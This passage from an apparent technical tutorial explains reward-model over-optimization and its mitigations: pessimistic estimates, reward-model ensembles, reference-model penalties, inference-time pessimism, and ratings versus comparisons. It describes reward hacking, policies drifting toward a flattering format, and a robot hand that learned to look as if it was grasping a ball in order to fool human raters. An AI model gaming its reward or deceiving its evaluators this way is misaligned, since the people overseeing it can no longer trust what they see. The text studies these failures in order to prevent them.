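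They repeated the test with noisy labels, drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, that disagreed with the gold model's ranking 33.6% of the time. The slow growth persisted, though the fit was slightly worse. However, they used the gold score to find the best n for each reward model, and a developer without access to the true reward could easily pick an n past the peak. They left tests with human preferences to future work.

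### Pessimistic reward estimates

A cautious learner can subtract a penalty from the estimated reward, as the LCB rule does. Zhu and colleagues adapt this idea to comparisons for rewards that are linear in known features φ. They score a policy by

(φ̄ − v)ᵀθ̂ − f · √( (φ̄ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ̄ − v) )

Here φ̄ is the average feature list of the policy's answers, θ̂ is the vector of estimated weights, and λ is a small constant. The matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the record, where x is the difference in features between two compared answers. The multiplier f shrinks in proportion to 1/√M if λ is small enough. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the learner needs the vector v to measure its uncertainty relative to a reference answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature list in the data.

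Their example of why the penalty matters has four answers, each with or without a long disclaimer and with or without a worked example. The disclaimer lowers the true reward by 1, and the worked example raises it by 0.1. Annotators compare the two answers with disclaimers M − 1 times, but compare the disclaimer-only answer with the plain one just once. In that single comparison, the annotator has a 27% chance of preferring the disclaimer. If so, ordinary maximum likelihood gives disclaimers a positive value, and the greedy learner picks an answer with one and loses at least 1 in reward. More comparisons of the first pair don't reduce this risk, so the expected regret stays above 0.1 however large M is.

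With the plain answer as the reference, the penalty on disclaimers stays large because only one comparison tested them, while the penalty on the worked example shrinks as M grows. The pessimistic learner therefore starts with the plain answer and adds the worked example once it has enough data, even though no annotator saw that combination.

The guarantee has a large constant when rewards can vary widely. An annotator will almost always pick the better answer whether the gap in reward is 5 or 6, so comparisons of very unequal answers give little information about the size of the gap. The multiplier f contains the factor 2 + e^b + e^(−b), where b is the largest reward the analyst allows. Raising b from 1 to 5 makes this factor about 30 times larger.

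The method also assumes fixed features, while a neural reward model usually learns its own. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks. For language models, they point to approximate methods, including penalties that keep the policy close to the reference model. They tested their estimators on simulated data.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

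A developer can also train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. Coste and colleagues compare three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k of an answer:

mean: r̄

worst case: min_i r_i

variance penalty: r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ_i (r_i − r̄)²

Suppose five models score one answer at 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and all five score another at 3.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 4 against 3.5, but its worst-case score is 3 and its penalised score with λ = 0.5 is 2. The second answer scores 3.5 on both measures, so it ranks higher under both cautious rules. The penalty uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, so doubling every score quadruples the penalty, and λ has to suit the scale of the scores.

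Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on labels from a gold model and, in some tests, made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule led to over-optimization, but averaging the models' scores did when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the reference model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

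All five models learned from the same comparisons and started from the same pretrained network. They differed only in the random weights of the last layer and the order of the data. If the record's single comparison of disclaimers has the wrong label, all five learn from it, so the variance penalty is small where it should be large. Eisenstein and others (2023) found that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

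Training each reward model on its own bootstrap sample of the data would make the models differ more, but Coste and colleagues trained every model on all the data because reward models trained on less data were less accurate.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a version that needs less computation, in which one network has three separate output layers. This version reached gold scores similar to those of three full models, and training took one pass through the data instead of three. However, the output layers share nearly all of the network, so they probably share more errors than separate models would. The similar scores may mean that the three separately trained models were not very independent either.

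### Staying near the reference model

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty when the policy makes an answer more likely than the reference model does. The learner then maximises the average of

r̂ − β · ln( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) )

where β now sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Take the flattering format again, with a score of 8 and a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, and suppose that all other answers score 0. With β = 1, the policy uses the format 75% of the time. With β = 2, it does so 5% of the time.

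A good answer that deserves its score of 8 would get the same penalty if it had the same reference probability, because the penalty depends on how rarely the reference model writes an answer, not on how many comparisons support its score. The penalty still works as a rough form of pessimism if the compared answers came from a similar model, since answers that are rare under the reference model are then also rare in the comparison data. Zhu and colleagues give this as a theoretical reason for such penalties.

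Experiments with the penalty have given mixed results. In tests by Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping training early. For a given divergence, it raised the small model's score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Coste and colleagues found that even a weak penalty prevented over-optimization when they combined it with an ensemble.

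*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some problems no value of β gives the best possible guarantee, because the weights exp(r̂/β) grow exponentially with the score. The paper recommends a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead, which makes the weights grow only linearly.

### Pessimism when choosing an answer

Huang and colleagues apply this penalty when the model answers a prompt, so it needs no further training. They first show why best-of-n sampling falls short. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the reference model. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as the reference model does, so the mean squared error on the answers it picks is at most nε². For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

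C/n + √(nε²)

Here C measures how well the reference model covers good answers. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, and the target policy is that model restricted to correct answers, then C is 10. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include a good one. The second term rises with n. When ε = 0.05, it is 0.2 for 16 answers and 1, the full range of the reward, for 400.

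With the best choice of n, the bound is of order (Cε²)^(1/3), while the best that any method can guarantee is of order √(Cε²). Cutting the reward model's error to an eighth therefore cuts the first bound to a quarter and the second to an eighth. Huang and colleagues reach the better rate with a method called inference-time pessimism:

1. Write n answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over these answers equals 1. This expression is an answer's weight.
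3. Go through a second batch of n answers, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose a model writes four answers equally often, with scores 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.6 and the method always returns the answer that scores 1. With β = 0.3, λ is 0.2, and it returns that answer two thirds of the time and the answer that scores 0.6 a third of the time.

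For a fixed β, generating more answers can't make the method rely on one rare mistake. When scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no weight exceeds about 11, so the method returns an overrated answer that the reference model writes once in 1,000 times at most about 1% of the time. Best-of-n with 10,000 answers would almost always include that answer and pick it.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on maths and science questions. The table shows results for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary answers.

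| Reward model | Best of 8,192 answers | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than no selection. It brought no gain with the two largest reward models. Huang and colleagues say that many of the differences across their tests are not statistically significant. They suggest that best-of-n suits questions with only right and wrong answers, where their theory predicts it will be near-optimal. The comparison also favours pessimism, because they report it at its best β but fix n at 8,192 for best-of-n. In some cases, best-of-n would have done better with fewer answers.

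The ideal β depends on C and ε, which a developer rarely knows. The method also bases its level of caution on the reference model's probabilities, so it can't distinguish a rare answer that annotators have compared many times from one they have never seen.

### Ratings or comparisons

Annotators could rate each answer, for instance from 0 to 10, instead of comparing answers. Comparisons have an advantage when annotators use the scale differently. If a strict annotator rates A and a generous one rates B, B may get the higher rating even though both would prefer A. A comparison avoids this problem because the same person judges both answers. Subtracting one rating from the other also avoids it when the same person gave both.

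Ratings also record how strongly people feel. Suppose nine annotators rate A at 7 and B at 6, while a tenth rates A at 0 and B at 10 because A contains a dangerous error. A wins 90% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model would score it 2.2 higher than B, but B has the higher average rating, 6.4 against 6.3.

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) provides a theoretical comparison of learning from human scores and learning from human comparisons. It finds that comparisons have no provable advantage when human bias and uncertainty affect both formats equally, and suggests that comparisons may succeed in practice because these problems affect them less.

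Suppose an annotator forms a noisy private rating of each answer and prefers the one with the higher rating. The two ratings determine the comparison, so they contain at least as much information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two ratings has a noise variance of about 3.3. After M pairs, the estimated gap then has a variance of 3.3/M from ratings and, for two nearly equal answers, 4/M from comparisons, which is a modest loss. For answers with a true gap of 3, the variance from comparisons is about 22/M, so comparisons need nearly seven times as many pairs as ratings to be equally precise. In practice, people may find it easier to choose between two answers than to rate them consistently, and the extra noise in their ratings could easily outweigh a modest loss of information.

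Developers often ask people to rank several answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and some developers train on these pairs as if they were separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but that fitting the whole ranking at once gives more precise estimates in large samples.

None of these formats corrects an error that most annotators share. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. People would have both preferred those videos in comparisons and rated them highly. Experiments with a gold model can't reveal this problem, because the gold model produces the labels and is also treated as the true reward. Finding the error requires an independent check, such as a touch sensor on the hand.
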